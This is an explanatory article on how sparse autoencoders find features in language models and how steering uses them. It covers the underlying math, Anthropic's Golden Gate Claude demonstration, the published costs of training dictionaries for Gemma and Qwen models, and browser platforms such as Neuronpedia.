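# Who can train sparse autoencoders and steer language models with modest resources

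## How researchers find features in a language model and steer with them

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through a few dozen layers, and predicts the next piece of text. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers in between stand for. Two of its tools are now used well beyond the big laboratories. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that breaks the model's internal numbers into separate concepts, such as French text or a bug in a piece of code. Steering changes the model's output by adding one of these concepts to the numbers, or removing it, while the model runs. Neither tool changes the model's weights (the billions of parameters set during training), so the model doesn't need to be retrained.

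Finding features in a language model and steering with them takes only a few steps and a little mathematics. How much a person can do with one rented GPU, the kind of chip that runs these models, or with no GPU, depends mostly on which of those steps someone else has already paid for.

### Activations and the trouble with single neurons

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it then computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each list has 4,096 numbers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026).

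Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer share one running activation, the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a communication channel that runs through the whole model. The token's starting numbers go in first. After that, each attention head (a component that brings in information from other tokens) and each MLP (a block that processes one token at a time) takes the stream as input, computes something, and adds the result back. For one layer:

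new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Each layer of the model adds its output to the residual stream. If a researcher also adds a vector at layer 12, it passes to all the later layers just as the model's own contributions do, which makes steering possible.

Researchers can look for concepts in a model's neurons, each a single number inside an MLP, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Most explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or better, meaning that it accounted for most of what activated the neuron. The scores were low partly because GPT-4 wrote worse explanations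 than humans did, but they also fitted what researchers had seen when they examined neurons by hand.

The usual explanation for this is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring features were then 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one feature's direction also picks up about 31% of its neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees). This error does little harm if the two features rarely occur together. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number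 of dimensions, so a network with thousands of dimensions has far more room for features.

There is a second reason not to look at single entries in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply a random invertible transformation to the representation and undo it in the weights that come next. The model would behave identically, but every individual entry would mean something else. Researchers therefore look for a direction, which is a particular mixture of all the entries. Elhage and colleagues give an example from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a rough gender direction.

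The case against neurons as units of analysis is weaker than it looked a few years ago. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, because the feature directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. In October 2026, a researcher at the startup Goodfire claimed that most neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Still, the tools that outsiders use today grew out of the older view.

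### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE learns candidate directions from data, without anyone naming the concepts in advance. It takes an activation x and puts it through two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies σ, a function that sets negative values (and in some versions small positive ones) to zero. The result, f(x), has one entry per feature, and nearly all are zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns form the SAE's dictionary. x̂ is the sum of those columns, weighted by f(x), plus another constant vector. To train the SAE, a researcher runs the language model over a large body of text, collects the activations at one layer, and adjusts the two matrices and the constants until x̂ is close to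 x, usually measured by the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖².

A dictionary with more columns than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in many ways, so good reconstruction alone does not make the features readable. For example, suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly by adding three times the first column to four times the second, or by using five times the third column. A sparsity rule favours the second solution because it has only one active feature, on the assumption that this feature corresponds to a real concept.

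McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a Google release of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, set out the common versions of the rule. Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of all active features to the training loss. This does reduce the number of active features, but it also rewards the SAE for shrinking the ones that remain. In the example above, an SAE could cut the 5 to 4.9, accept a slightly wrong reconstruction, and come out ahead. A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping only the K largest entries of f(x) and setting the rest to zero. The JumpReLU version, which Google uses, learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes anything below it, while the loss penalises the number of active features:

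loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here λ sets how heavily sparsity counts against accuracy.

A sparse autoencoder's width is the number of features in its dictionary, and its L0 is the number of features active on a given token, usually reported as an average. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the Qwen Team trained dictionaries of about 65,000 features, sixteen times the length of the activation, and let either 50 or 100 of them be active at once. At the lower setting, fewer than one feature in a thousand is active on any token.

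Dictionaries with more features can capture finer concepts, but with diminishing returns. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and found that rarer concepts tended to need larger dictionaries. But about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. That left about 12 million working features in the largest. All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so their reconstructions missed up to 35% of it.

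A trained SAE produces numbered, unnamed directions. To name one, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. Researchers call this automated interpretation when a language model does it. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, grade how well each feature's description matched the text on which it fired, using roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features. The match was consistently good for strong activations but worse for weak ones. They had more trouble testing whether a feature fires every time its concept appears, and left that question largely open.

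Were these features just the old neurons under new names? Apparently not: for 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from the 1-million dictionary, even the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were also clearly easier to explain. None of this proves that a dictionary contains the concepts the model really uses. Shi and colleagues treat SAE features as estimates of unknown quantities, which seems the right way to think of them. (McDougall and colleagues go so far as to call the learned directions "latents", to keep the word "feature" for the thing they hope to find.)

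McDougall and colleagues also released transcoders, which are networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Transcoders are mainly useful for tracing how features in one layer affect features in later layers.

### Steering

Steering needs one line of arithmetic. Write h for the activation at some layer, d for a direction, and α for a number that sets the strength:

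h' = h + αd

The model then continues its computation with h' in place of the original activation. This pushes the output toward the concept if α is positive and away from it if α is negative.

There are two usual sources for d. One needs no SAE at all. The researcher collects some texts that show a concept and some that don't, runs the model on both sets, and subtracts the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. People call the result a difference-of-means vector. Suppose that a model's activations have only three entries, that the average is (2, 0, 1) on polite texts and (0, 0, 1) on neutral ones. Then

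d = (2, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 0)

The third entry cancels because both sets share it. Now take a new activation (1, 1, 1) and steer it with α = 0.5:

h' = (1, 1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0, 0) = (2, 1, 1)

Only the "politeness" entry has changed. In a real model, the vector d has thousands of entries, most of them nonzero, and it also reflects any other differences between the two sets of texts. If the polite examples are all longer, part of d represents length, so the quality of the vector depends on how carefully researchers choose the examples.

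The vector d can also come from an SAE, as the decoder column of a chosen feature. The hard part is choosing one feature from tens of thousands. A user can search the features' written descriptions, or use contrasting examples again, comparing each feature's average value on the two sets and taking the one with the largest gap. The Qwen Team describe a case in which a Qwen3 model unexpectedly slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked the features active on the faulty answer, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. In another case, they switched on a feature for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern Chinese story in a literary style. Both are single demonstrations, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

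The size of the push depends on the steering vector's length as well as on α. The vector (2, 0, 0) has length 2, so α = 0.5 moves the activation by one unit. Gemma Scope 2 fixes its decoder columns at length 1, so the same push along one of them requires α = 1. Some researchers avoid this problem by clamping, which means holding a feature at a chosen value whatever the input. To clamp feature i at the value c, they add (c − f_i(x)) times its decoder column to the activation, so the strength varies from token to token.

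### The Golden Gate Bridge

Before 2024, researchers had steered mostly small models. Templeton and colleagues made the idea famous in May 2024, when they published a study that steered a commercial chatbot, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, partly because the stream is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

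One feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had trained on text alone. When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Some of their less famous examples are better evidence. When they clamped a feature for errors in code to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they clamped the same feature to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model printed the result that the corrected program would have given. With a feature for addition switched on, the model said that a function that multiplied 1 by 2 returned 3.

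These tests are persuasive because the researchers named each feature from the texts that activate it, then intervened in texts where it was inactive, and the effects matched the names. However, they had picked features with simple interpretations, and they described their collection as incomplete. They also found features related to deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, but warned readers not to conclude much from the existence of these features, since a feature for lying may show only that the model has the concept of a lie.

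Later that week, Anthropic put the steered model online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When the programmer Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". He called the model "absurdly fun and weird" in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*. The intervention changed only the model's activations. Anthropic stressed that it had not used a hidden prompt telling the model to play a bridge, or fine-tuned it on extra data about bridges.

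### Why the weights come first

Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment. Readers could browse example texts for the published features, and for one day they could talk to a model with one feature turned up. They could not choose another feature, try a different strength or check what else had changed inside the model. Anthropic kept the model proprietary and did not disclose its size.

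The practical obstacle is access to the model's activations. A researcher has to read them as the model runs to find d, and change them to steer. Anyone who has the weights can do both with a short piece of code that interrupts the computation at a chosen layer. A chat window only accepts and returns text, and an ordinary paid interface for programmers does much the same, so an outsider can't add αd. A dictionary from another model doesn't help, because each SAE is specific to one layer of one model.

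Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only in the ways its owner allows. The owner could in principle offer steering as a service, and Golden Gate Claude was a very small example of this. But the owner would decide which features to offer and for how long.

Outsiders don't need the developer's permission to study the internals of an open-weight model. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes how the company trained an SAE on Meta's Llama-3-8B, using a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The company labelled the features automatically and used them to steer the model. Developers of open-weight models have since begun to publish SAEs as well as the weights.

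| Dictionaries | Model | Can outsiders download the model? | Width | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, size unpublished | No | 1 million to 34 million | under 300 on average |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Yes | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters | Yes | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

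For the Gemma and Qwen models in the table, a newcomer can skip SAE training and start from the published columns of W_dec, or try features in a web browser on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for exploring and steering models. A difference-of-means vector doesn't need an SAE. If a model has no published SAE, a researcher who wants one needs someone to train it. McDougall and colleagues think producing a full set of good SAEs takes a lot of resources compared with producing a steering vector.

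## Training records: what a sparse autoencoder costs

The cost of an SAE ranges from a few dollars, for one layer of a small old model, to a sizeable fraction of the cost of training a language model, for a set of SAEs that covers every layer. Model size explains part of this range, and much of the rest comes from which steps people count. The full process involves running the language model over a lot of text to produce activations, storing them, fitting the dictionary to them, and working out what the features mean. Some of the cheapest published records leave out one of these steps, either because someone else had already done it or because nobody did it.

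### Four separate bills

Running the language model usually takes more compute than training a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. An SAE with 16,384 features, for activations of 4,096 numbers, has about 134 million parameters, so training it takes about 0.8 billion operations per token. Running a 9-billion-parameter language model takes about 18 billion, or perhaps half that if the run stops at a middle layer.

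Kroonen AI (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, trained a dictionary of exactly this size on one layer of such a model. The company used an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and about 50 million tokens of text. The job took about four hours. Collecting activations, at about 5,440 tokens per second, took a little over two and a half hours, and fitting the dictionary took less than an hour and a half.

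Activations are hard to store because they take up far more room than text. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, reports that a token of text takes up 2 bytes and its activation at a single layer about 8,000. The developers therefore generated activations during training instead of saving them in advance. They ran the language model to fill a buffer with activations, shuffled them, trained the SAE on them, and ran the model again whenever half the buffer had been used.

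Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, saved all their activations to disk rather than regenerating them when they trained *Gemma Scope*, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Activations for 8 billion tokens at one location in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TiB (110 terabytes). The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, and expected this to be true in general.

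Storing activations may not be cheaper than regenerating them for someone who rents. Amazon has charged about $0.79 per terabyte per day for cloud storage, so 100 TiB would cost about $870 for ten days. At Kroonen AI's collection speed, one RTX 4090 could regenerate 8 billion tokens' worth of activations in about 410 hours, or roughly $205 at 50 cents an hour. The comparison is crude because the models and number formats differ, but on these figures storage is cheaper only if the researcher would otherwise regenerate the same data more than four times in those ten days. Storage therefore suits a lab that trains dozens of SAEs on the same text better than a hobbyist who wants one dictionary. The hobbyist would also need fast disks, since Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 GiB per second to supply a single SAE.

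The cost of describing features grows with their number. In the automated interpretation method that McDougall and colleagues used, each feature needs at least two calls to a language model, one to write the description and one to test it on a shuffled set of texts. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source pipeline for automated interpretation in 2024. It estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 (0.09 cents per feature) with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices have changed since then, so this is only a rough guide, but at the Llama rate, describing a dictionary can easily cost more than training it.

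### Dictionaries for a few dollars

The best-known cheap SAEs are for GPT-2 small, a model whose activations have only 768 numbers. Joseph Bloom released twelve of them, one per layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). He had recently trained a dictionary of about 50,000 features on 1 billion tokens, which took 20 hours on an A6000 GPU and cost about $10. By the time of the release, he could train 25,000 features on 300 million tokens in 3 hours, with similar accuracy. At the same 50 cents an hour, training all twelve would cost about $18. Describing their 295,000 features at EleutherAI's rate would cost about $255.

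The SAEs' reconstructions were decent. When Bloom used them in place of the model's activations, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.3 to at most 3.57, depending on the layer. He at first credited much of the speed-up to "ghost gradients", an extra training term meant to bring dead features back into use. Within a day of publication, a reader found an error in his code. After further tests, Bloom concluded that the ghost gradients hadn't worked as intended, and that he had fewer dead features partly because he had made the dictionary smaller.

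Another developer later trained a GPT-2 dictionary of nearly the same size, again on 300 million tokens, in 26 minutes on a GPU with 16 GB of memory. That time excludes generating the activations, which the developer had already stored in Amazon's cloud. The speed also depended on an unusual design, the Switch SAE, which divides the dictionary into 32 parts and sends each activation to only one of them. An ordinary TopK SAE on the same machine processed about 17,500 tokens per second, so the job would have taken nearly five hours.

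By 2026, individuals and tiny companies had moved on from GPT-2 and were training SAEs for current open-weight models. *qwen3 0.6b SAE* covers every layer of the smallest Qwen3 model and took around 3 hours to train on one rented RTX 6000 Ada. In *Qwen3.6-27B Full-Stack TopK SAEs*, Vicentino (2026) trained eleven SAEs at once for a model with 27 billion parameters, on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory. To make them fit, Vicentino stored the optimiser state in 16 bits and gave each SAE 8 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, compared with 13 times in a more careful run, and accepted some loss of quality. Vicentino's website, OpenInterp, lists the more careful run at about 65,000 features and 200 million tokens but gives no price.

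*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* contains SAEs that one user trained for all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B. Each dictionary has 40,960 features and was trained on 110 million tokens, nearly all of them code. Together the dictionaries have about 27 billion parameters, as many as the language model itself. Depending on the layer, they leave 6% to 23% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The user wanted them to choose features for training a "draft" model, a small model that saves time by guessing the large model's next tokens. The suite shows that one person can train SAEs for every layer of a model this size, but the published description gives neither the hardware nor the cost.

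### Training on less data

A training set of 110 million tokens is small compared with the 4 billion to 16 billion that Google used for each Gemma Scope dictionary. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, listed in the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, gives some idea of how much the smaller budget reduces quality. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on 128 million to 1.28 billion tokens and measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

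| Features | Best explained variance, 128 million tokens | Best explained variance, 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 63.9% | 65.3% |
| 32,000 | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 67.3% | 72.0% |

Ten times as much training gains about one and a half points with 16,000 features, which hardly seems worth the money, and almost five with 128,000. Someone who can train on only 100 million tokens should therefore choose a small dictionary, because most of the extra features in a large one won't have had enough training data to be useful.

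Koriagin and colleagues mainly ask how many of the training tokens have to be different. With a budget of 1.28 billion tokens, a researcher can store 1.28 billion activations and use each once, or store fewer and reuse them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the full set takes up 9.54 TiB. With 16,000 features, the team got within half a percentage point of the best result by storing 20 million activations and using each 64 times. Those activations take up about 153 GiB, which fits on a laptop. With 128,000 features, they needed 160 million activations (1.19 TiB), each used eight times.

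They summarise the value of replay as an effective number of activations:

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different activations, R is the number of extra passes over them, and R* is a constant fitted to the paper's results. In the simpler of the formula's two versions, R* is 13.7, so 20 million activations replayed 64 times are equivalent to about 290 million fresh ones, and more passes would add almost nothing. The 160 million activations replayed eight times are equivalent to slightly more than 1 billion. In the version that fitted better, R* shrinks as the dictionary grows, so extra passes stop helping sooner for large dictionaries.

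Replay can't teach an SAE about a feature that never occurs in the stored set. If a feature occurs with probability p on each token, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from U of them is (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about a 14% chance of being absent from a set of 20 million. Even if it is present, the SAE will probably train on only two or three examples of it, repeatedly. This would barely affect explained variance, because such a rare feature contributes so little to the total. The automated interpretation scores suggest that explained variance may be an incomplete guide in a similar way. The differences were small, but with 32,000 features and a budget of 640 million tokens, explained variance levelled off at 40 million different activations, while the interpretation score took 160 million to come close to its best value.

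The advertised 8- to 64-fold saving is in disk space. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure training time, and they ran each configuration in the main experiment only once. The saving in computing depends on how much of the total computing goes to running the language model. For Kroonen AI, a second pass over the stored activations would have taken up to another hour and a half, compared with four hours for a second run from scratch, which is a substantial saving but far less than 64-fold.

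### A million features on one GPU

GPU memory limits the training of very large dictionaries before money does. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a Goodfire researcher posting as chanind-goodfire tested how much memory one can save by storing numbers with fewer bits. The main result is a dictionary of 1,048,576 features that trains on a single H100, a data-centre GPU.

The language model was Gemma-2-2b, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. The encoder and the decoder each need one parameter for every pairing of an activation entry with a feature:

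2 × 2,304 × 1,048,576 ≈ 4.8 billion parameters

In full precision, each parameter takes 16 bytes during training. Four hold the parameter, four hold its gradient (the direction in which it should change), and eight hold two running averages that Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps for every parameter. Together, the parameters need about 72 GiB, and this H100 had 79 GiB of usable memory. The remaining 7 GiB would have to hold the language model and all the intermediate results. But a batch of 4,096 tokens produces a value for every feature at every token, and these values alone take 16 GiB in full precision.

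The Goodfire study saved memory in two ways. Its author stored the weights in 16 bits and Adam's averages in 8, which reduced the weights and the averages to about 9 GiB each. The author also processed the features in blocks of 65,536 and recalculated intermediate values when needed instead of keeping them in memory. This made each training step about 30% to 40% slower in tests with smaller dictionaries. With Gemma loaded on the same GPU, memory use peaked at 56.5 GiB.

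Each training step took 0.7831 seconds and covered 4,096 tokens. At that speed, a run of 500 million tokens, the length of the study's main experiments, would take about 26.6 hours. It would cost about $80 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Describing a million features at EleutherAI's rate would add about $900.

Nobody has reported doing that full run. The author trained the million-feature dictionary for 200 steps, which takes under three minutes and covers about 820,000 tokens, fewer than one per feature. The author says this shows only that the dictionary trains. The study measured quality up to 524,288 features, and larger dictionaries did no better on its main benchmark. Probes (simple classifiers) built on the SAE's features scored between 0.77 and 0.79 with dictionaries from 32,768 to 524,288 features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So there isn't yet much reason to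 want the million-feature dictionary, at least for this layer of this model and this kind of task.

Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits saved memory but caused a problem that the usual tests didn't detect. Scores on the probing benchmark changed by no more than the noise between repeated runs. The author then tested the SAEs on the first token of each text, which the training data had left out. Language models tend to produce huge activations there, about 14 times the ordinary size in Gemma and 55 times in the Qwen model that the study also tested. On these first tokens, the 8-bit version's reconstruction errors were 23 times as large as the full-precision version's for Gemma and about 6 times as large for Qwen. Other special tokens with large activations showed the same problem, but tokens with unusually small activations didn't, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain it.

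Stochastic rounding removed most of the damage. Suppose the true value is 0.3 and the computer can store only 0 or 1. Ordinary rounding gives 0 every time, so many small updates can be lost. Stochastic rounding gives 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, which is right on average. With it, the error on Gemma's first tokens fell to about twice the full-precision level, while each step took 1.6% longer and used no extra memory. The author therefore recommends 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages with stochastic rounding.

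How much the remaining error matters depends on the use. Many researchers leave these tokens out. Lieberum and colleagues didn't train on the markers that open and close a text, and the Qwen Team removed activations of extreme size. But the error would affect someone who monitors or steers a model on every token, including the first.

JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each feature, had a different problem. With identical settings, the full-precision version ended up with about 17 active features per token and the 8-bit version with about 70. Stochastic rounding raised the count further, to 86. The training loss showed no sign of the problem. In a shorter run, the author found that rounding was erasing most of the updates to the thresholds, and that storing Adam's averages for the thresholds in full precision largely fixed this. The evidence comes from a single run, but anyone who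 trains a JumpReLU SAE with limited memory should check the number of active features before trusting the result.

### What the laboratories spent

Training a single SAE from a laboratory's collection doesn't take an especially large amount of compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which date from 2018, could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The total compute grew because Google wanted SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of two models, at several levels of sparsity. The resulting collection, Gemma Scope, has more than 400 SAEs counting each location and width once, and more than 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity.

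Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, plus about 20 PiB of stored activations. The 15% excludes the compute used to produce the labels from which Gemma 2 9B learned. In their paper, Lieberum and colleagues put the total at over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²². An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 42,000 hours. At $3 an hour, that is roughly $125,000 before storage. This estimate is rough, and Google used its own chips, but the order of magnitude is probably right. A university department could just about afford that, but a student couldn't.

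For the second version, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, which would cost about $87,000 a day at the Amazon price above, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. The release covers more models than the first and includes dictionaries that span several layers. Cross-layer transcoders are expensive because they connect each layer to all later ones, so their size grows with the square of the number of layers. Google trained them only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models. It also saved money by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones, and the dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma from those for the base versions. Google hasn't published how much computing it used in total.

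*Qwen-Scope* is similarly ambitious, although it covers only the residual stream. Its 14 groups each have one dictionary per layer, for a total of 544 dictionaries and about 37 million features. Describing all the features at EleutherAI's rate would cost over $30,000. The Qwen Team published the training settings but not the cost. They used Alibaba's own pretraining data, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly.

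| Release | Coverage | Published scale | Licence for the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | About 20 PiB stored, 15% of Gemma 2 9B's training compute | CC-BY-4.0 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Every layer of five Gemma 3 models, 270 million to 27 billion parameters, base and chat versions | About 110 petabytes stored, over 1 trillion parameters trained | CC-BY-4.0 |
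| *Qwen-Scope* | Every layer of seven Qwen models, 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters | 14 groups of SAEs, no cost given | Qwen's own licence |

The "open" dictionaries come under quite different licences. Google's are under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose, including a commercial one, as long as they credit Google. The Gemma 2 models themselves have a separate, custom licence. The Qwen Team's dictionaries come under Qwen's own licence, and the team's notice to users forbids using them to produce harmful content, or to interfere with a model's capabilities for anything other than scientific research. Anyone who breaks these rules loses the right to use the dictionaries. A company that wanted to steer a Qwen model in a commercial product would probably need legal advice first.

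A person who downloads the files needs little skill to do any of this. SAELens, an open-source library, loads published dictionaries and trains new ones. The Goodfire study used it for its experiments. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b*, a page of the library's documentation, lists the Qwen Team's dictionaries for that model layer by layer, each ready to load.

Some of the largest dictionaries are of little use to outsiders. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 in 2024, but GPT-4, like Claude 3 Sonnet, is a closed model. Goodfire has released dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, two open-weight models much larger than those covered by the Google and Qwen collections. These dictionaries are free, but the language models are expensive to run. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 GB, so it needs two 80 GB GPUs just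 to hold its weights. DeepSeek R1 needs at least nine, even at one byte per parameter.

### Costs missing from the records

A training record is good evidence that a dictionary of a certain size fits on certain hardware, and it gives a fair idea of what training costs when nothing goes wrong. It is much weaker evidence that the dictionary is good. Kroonen AI, for example, reports the final training loss and the absence of dead features, but neither shows whether the features correspond to real concepts.

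Training often goes wrong, too. While layer 16 of the Qwen3-0.6B set was training, its developer absent-mindedly changed the capitalisation of the project's name. This forced a restart, and a flaw in the restart left layer 17 well below the expected accuracy. The developer reports this at the top of the page. In the Goodfire study, all eleven ways of storing the numbers at first hit the same memory limit, because a few tiny values in full precision were forcing the largest table in the computation into full precision as well. Fixing this cut peak memory use by nearly half. The price of a 26.6-hour run doesn't include the time it took to find that bug.

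It also excludes the experiments used to choose the settings. Goodfire's comparison of number formats used 72 SAEs, each trained on 500 million tokens, for a total of 36 billion. Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 SAEs for their main experiment, using about 65 billion tokens in total, about 50 times as many as in the longest single run in their paper. Later users don't have to repeat these experiments if the settings carry over to their own model.

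Labour is harder to price, and the published records contain almost no information about it. Bloom did his $10 run as part of a mentorship programme. Two experienced interpretability researchers advised him, and two grant-makers funded the work. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind credited ten people and thanked another 27. A few months' salary for ten AI researchers would almost certainly exceed the $125,000 estimated above for computing.

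## Platform records: what can be done without a GPU, and who pays for it

A person without a GPU can look up features and use them to steer a model, as long as someone else keeps the model running. Three services have let the public do this. Neuronpedia works in a web browser. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American project, runs code that researchers send to it. Goodfire offered a steering demo and a programming interface, but retired both in February 2026. Neuronpedia and NDIF are free to use, so grants, gifts and public money have to pay for the GPUs.

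### Neuronpedia's turn from neurons to features

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created Neuronpedia. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recounts that he started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI and more data from Neuroscope, a project of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. It soon became a game as well, with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote explanations of neurons, and a language model scored them. Lin hoped to use the results to fine-tune models to explain neurons accurately.

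Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's, though OpenAI had found most of GPT-4's explanations to be poor. By 2025 the site held 60 million features, far more than volunteers could have explained.

Lin closed the game in early 2024 and rebuilt the site for people who work with SAEs. Joseph Bloom, who had trained the cheap GPT-2 dictionaries, had recommended the rebuild. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) reports more than 600,000 feature pages, all generated from SAEs, and acknowledges that the automatic explanations were "not currently amazing". In March 2024 the site also opened an API (an interface that lets programs make requests), which Neuronpedia believes was the first for interpretability.

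Lin released the code and over 4 TB of data in March 2025. The data covered 11 models and included more than 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. Anyone can now run a private or public copy of the site with their own model and dictionaries. Lin and his colleagues spent two months preparing the release, with most other changes on hold, and he still named poor documentation as the biggest risk.

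The site has kept growing. In October 2026 it listed 40 models and held more than 5 TB of data. Much of the growth came from one source of dictionaries, Google's Gemma Scope 2. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64 million features from it, about as many as the whole site had held the year before.

### One session, step by step

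A session usually starts with the user typing a concept into a search box, and the site looks for features whose written descriptions are close to it in meaning. The quality of the results therefore depends on the descriptions. Neuronpedia shows two descriptions for one GPT-2 feature. GPT-3.5 identified no clear pattern and tentatively suggested "technical details, data visualization projects, research updates, and study guides", while the newer GPT-4o mini produced "references to blog posts and articles". A search for blog posts would find this feature only through the GPT-4o mini description.

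Goodfire (2024), in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more systematic problem with its own labels. Many of the features that most influence a model's answer fire on punctuation or on the special tokens that divide up a chat. A language model labelling these features from examples describes the punctuation mark and misses the information the feature carries about the surrounding text. Searching by text is therefore often better than searching by label. The user pastes in a text, and the site runs the model on it and shows the strongest features, regardless of their labels.

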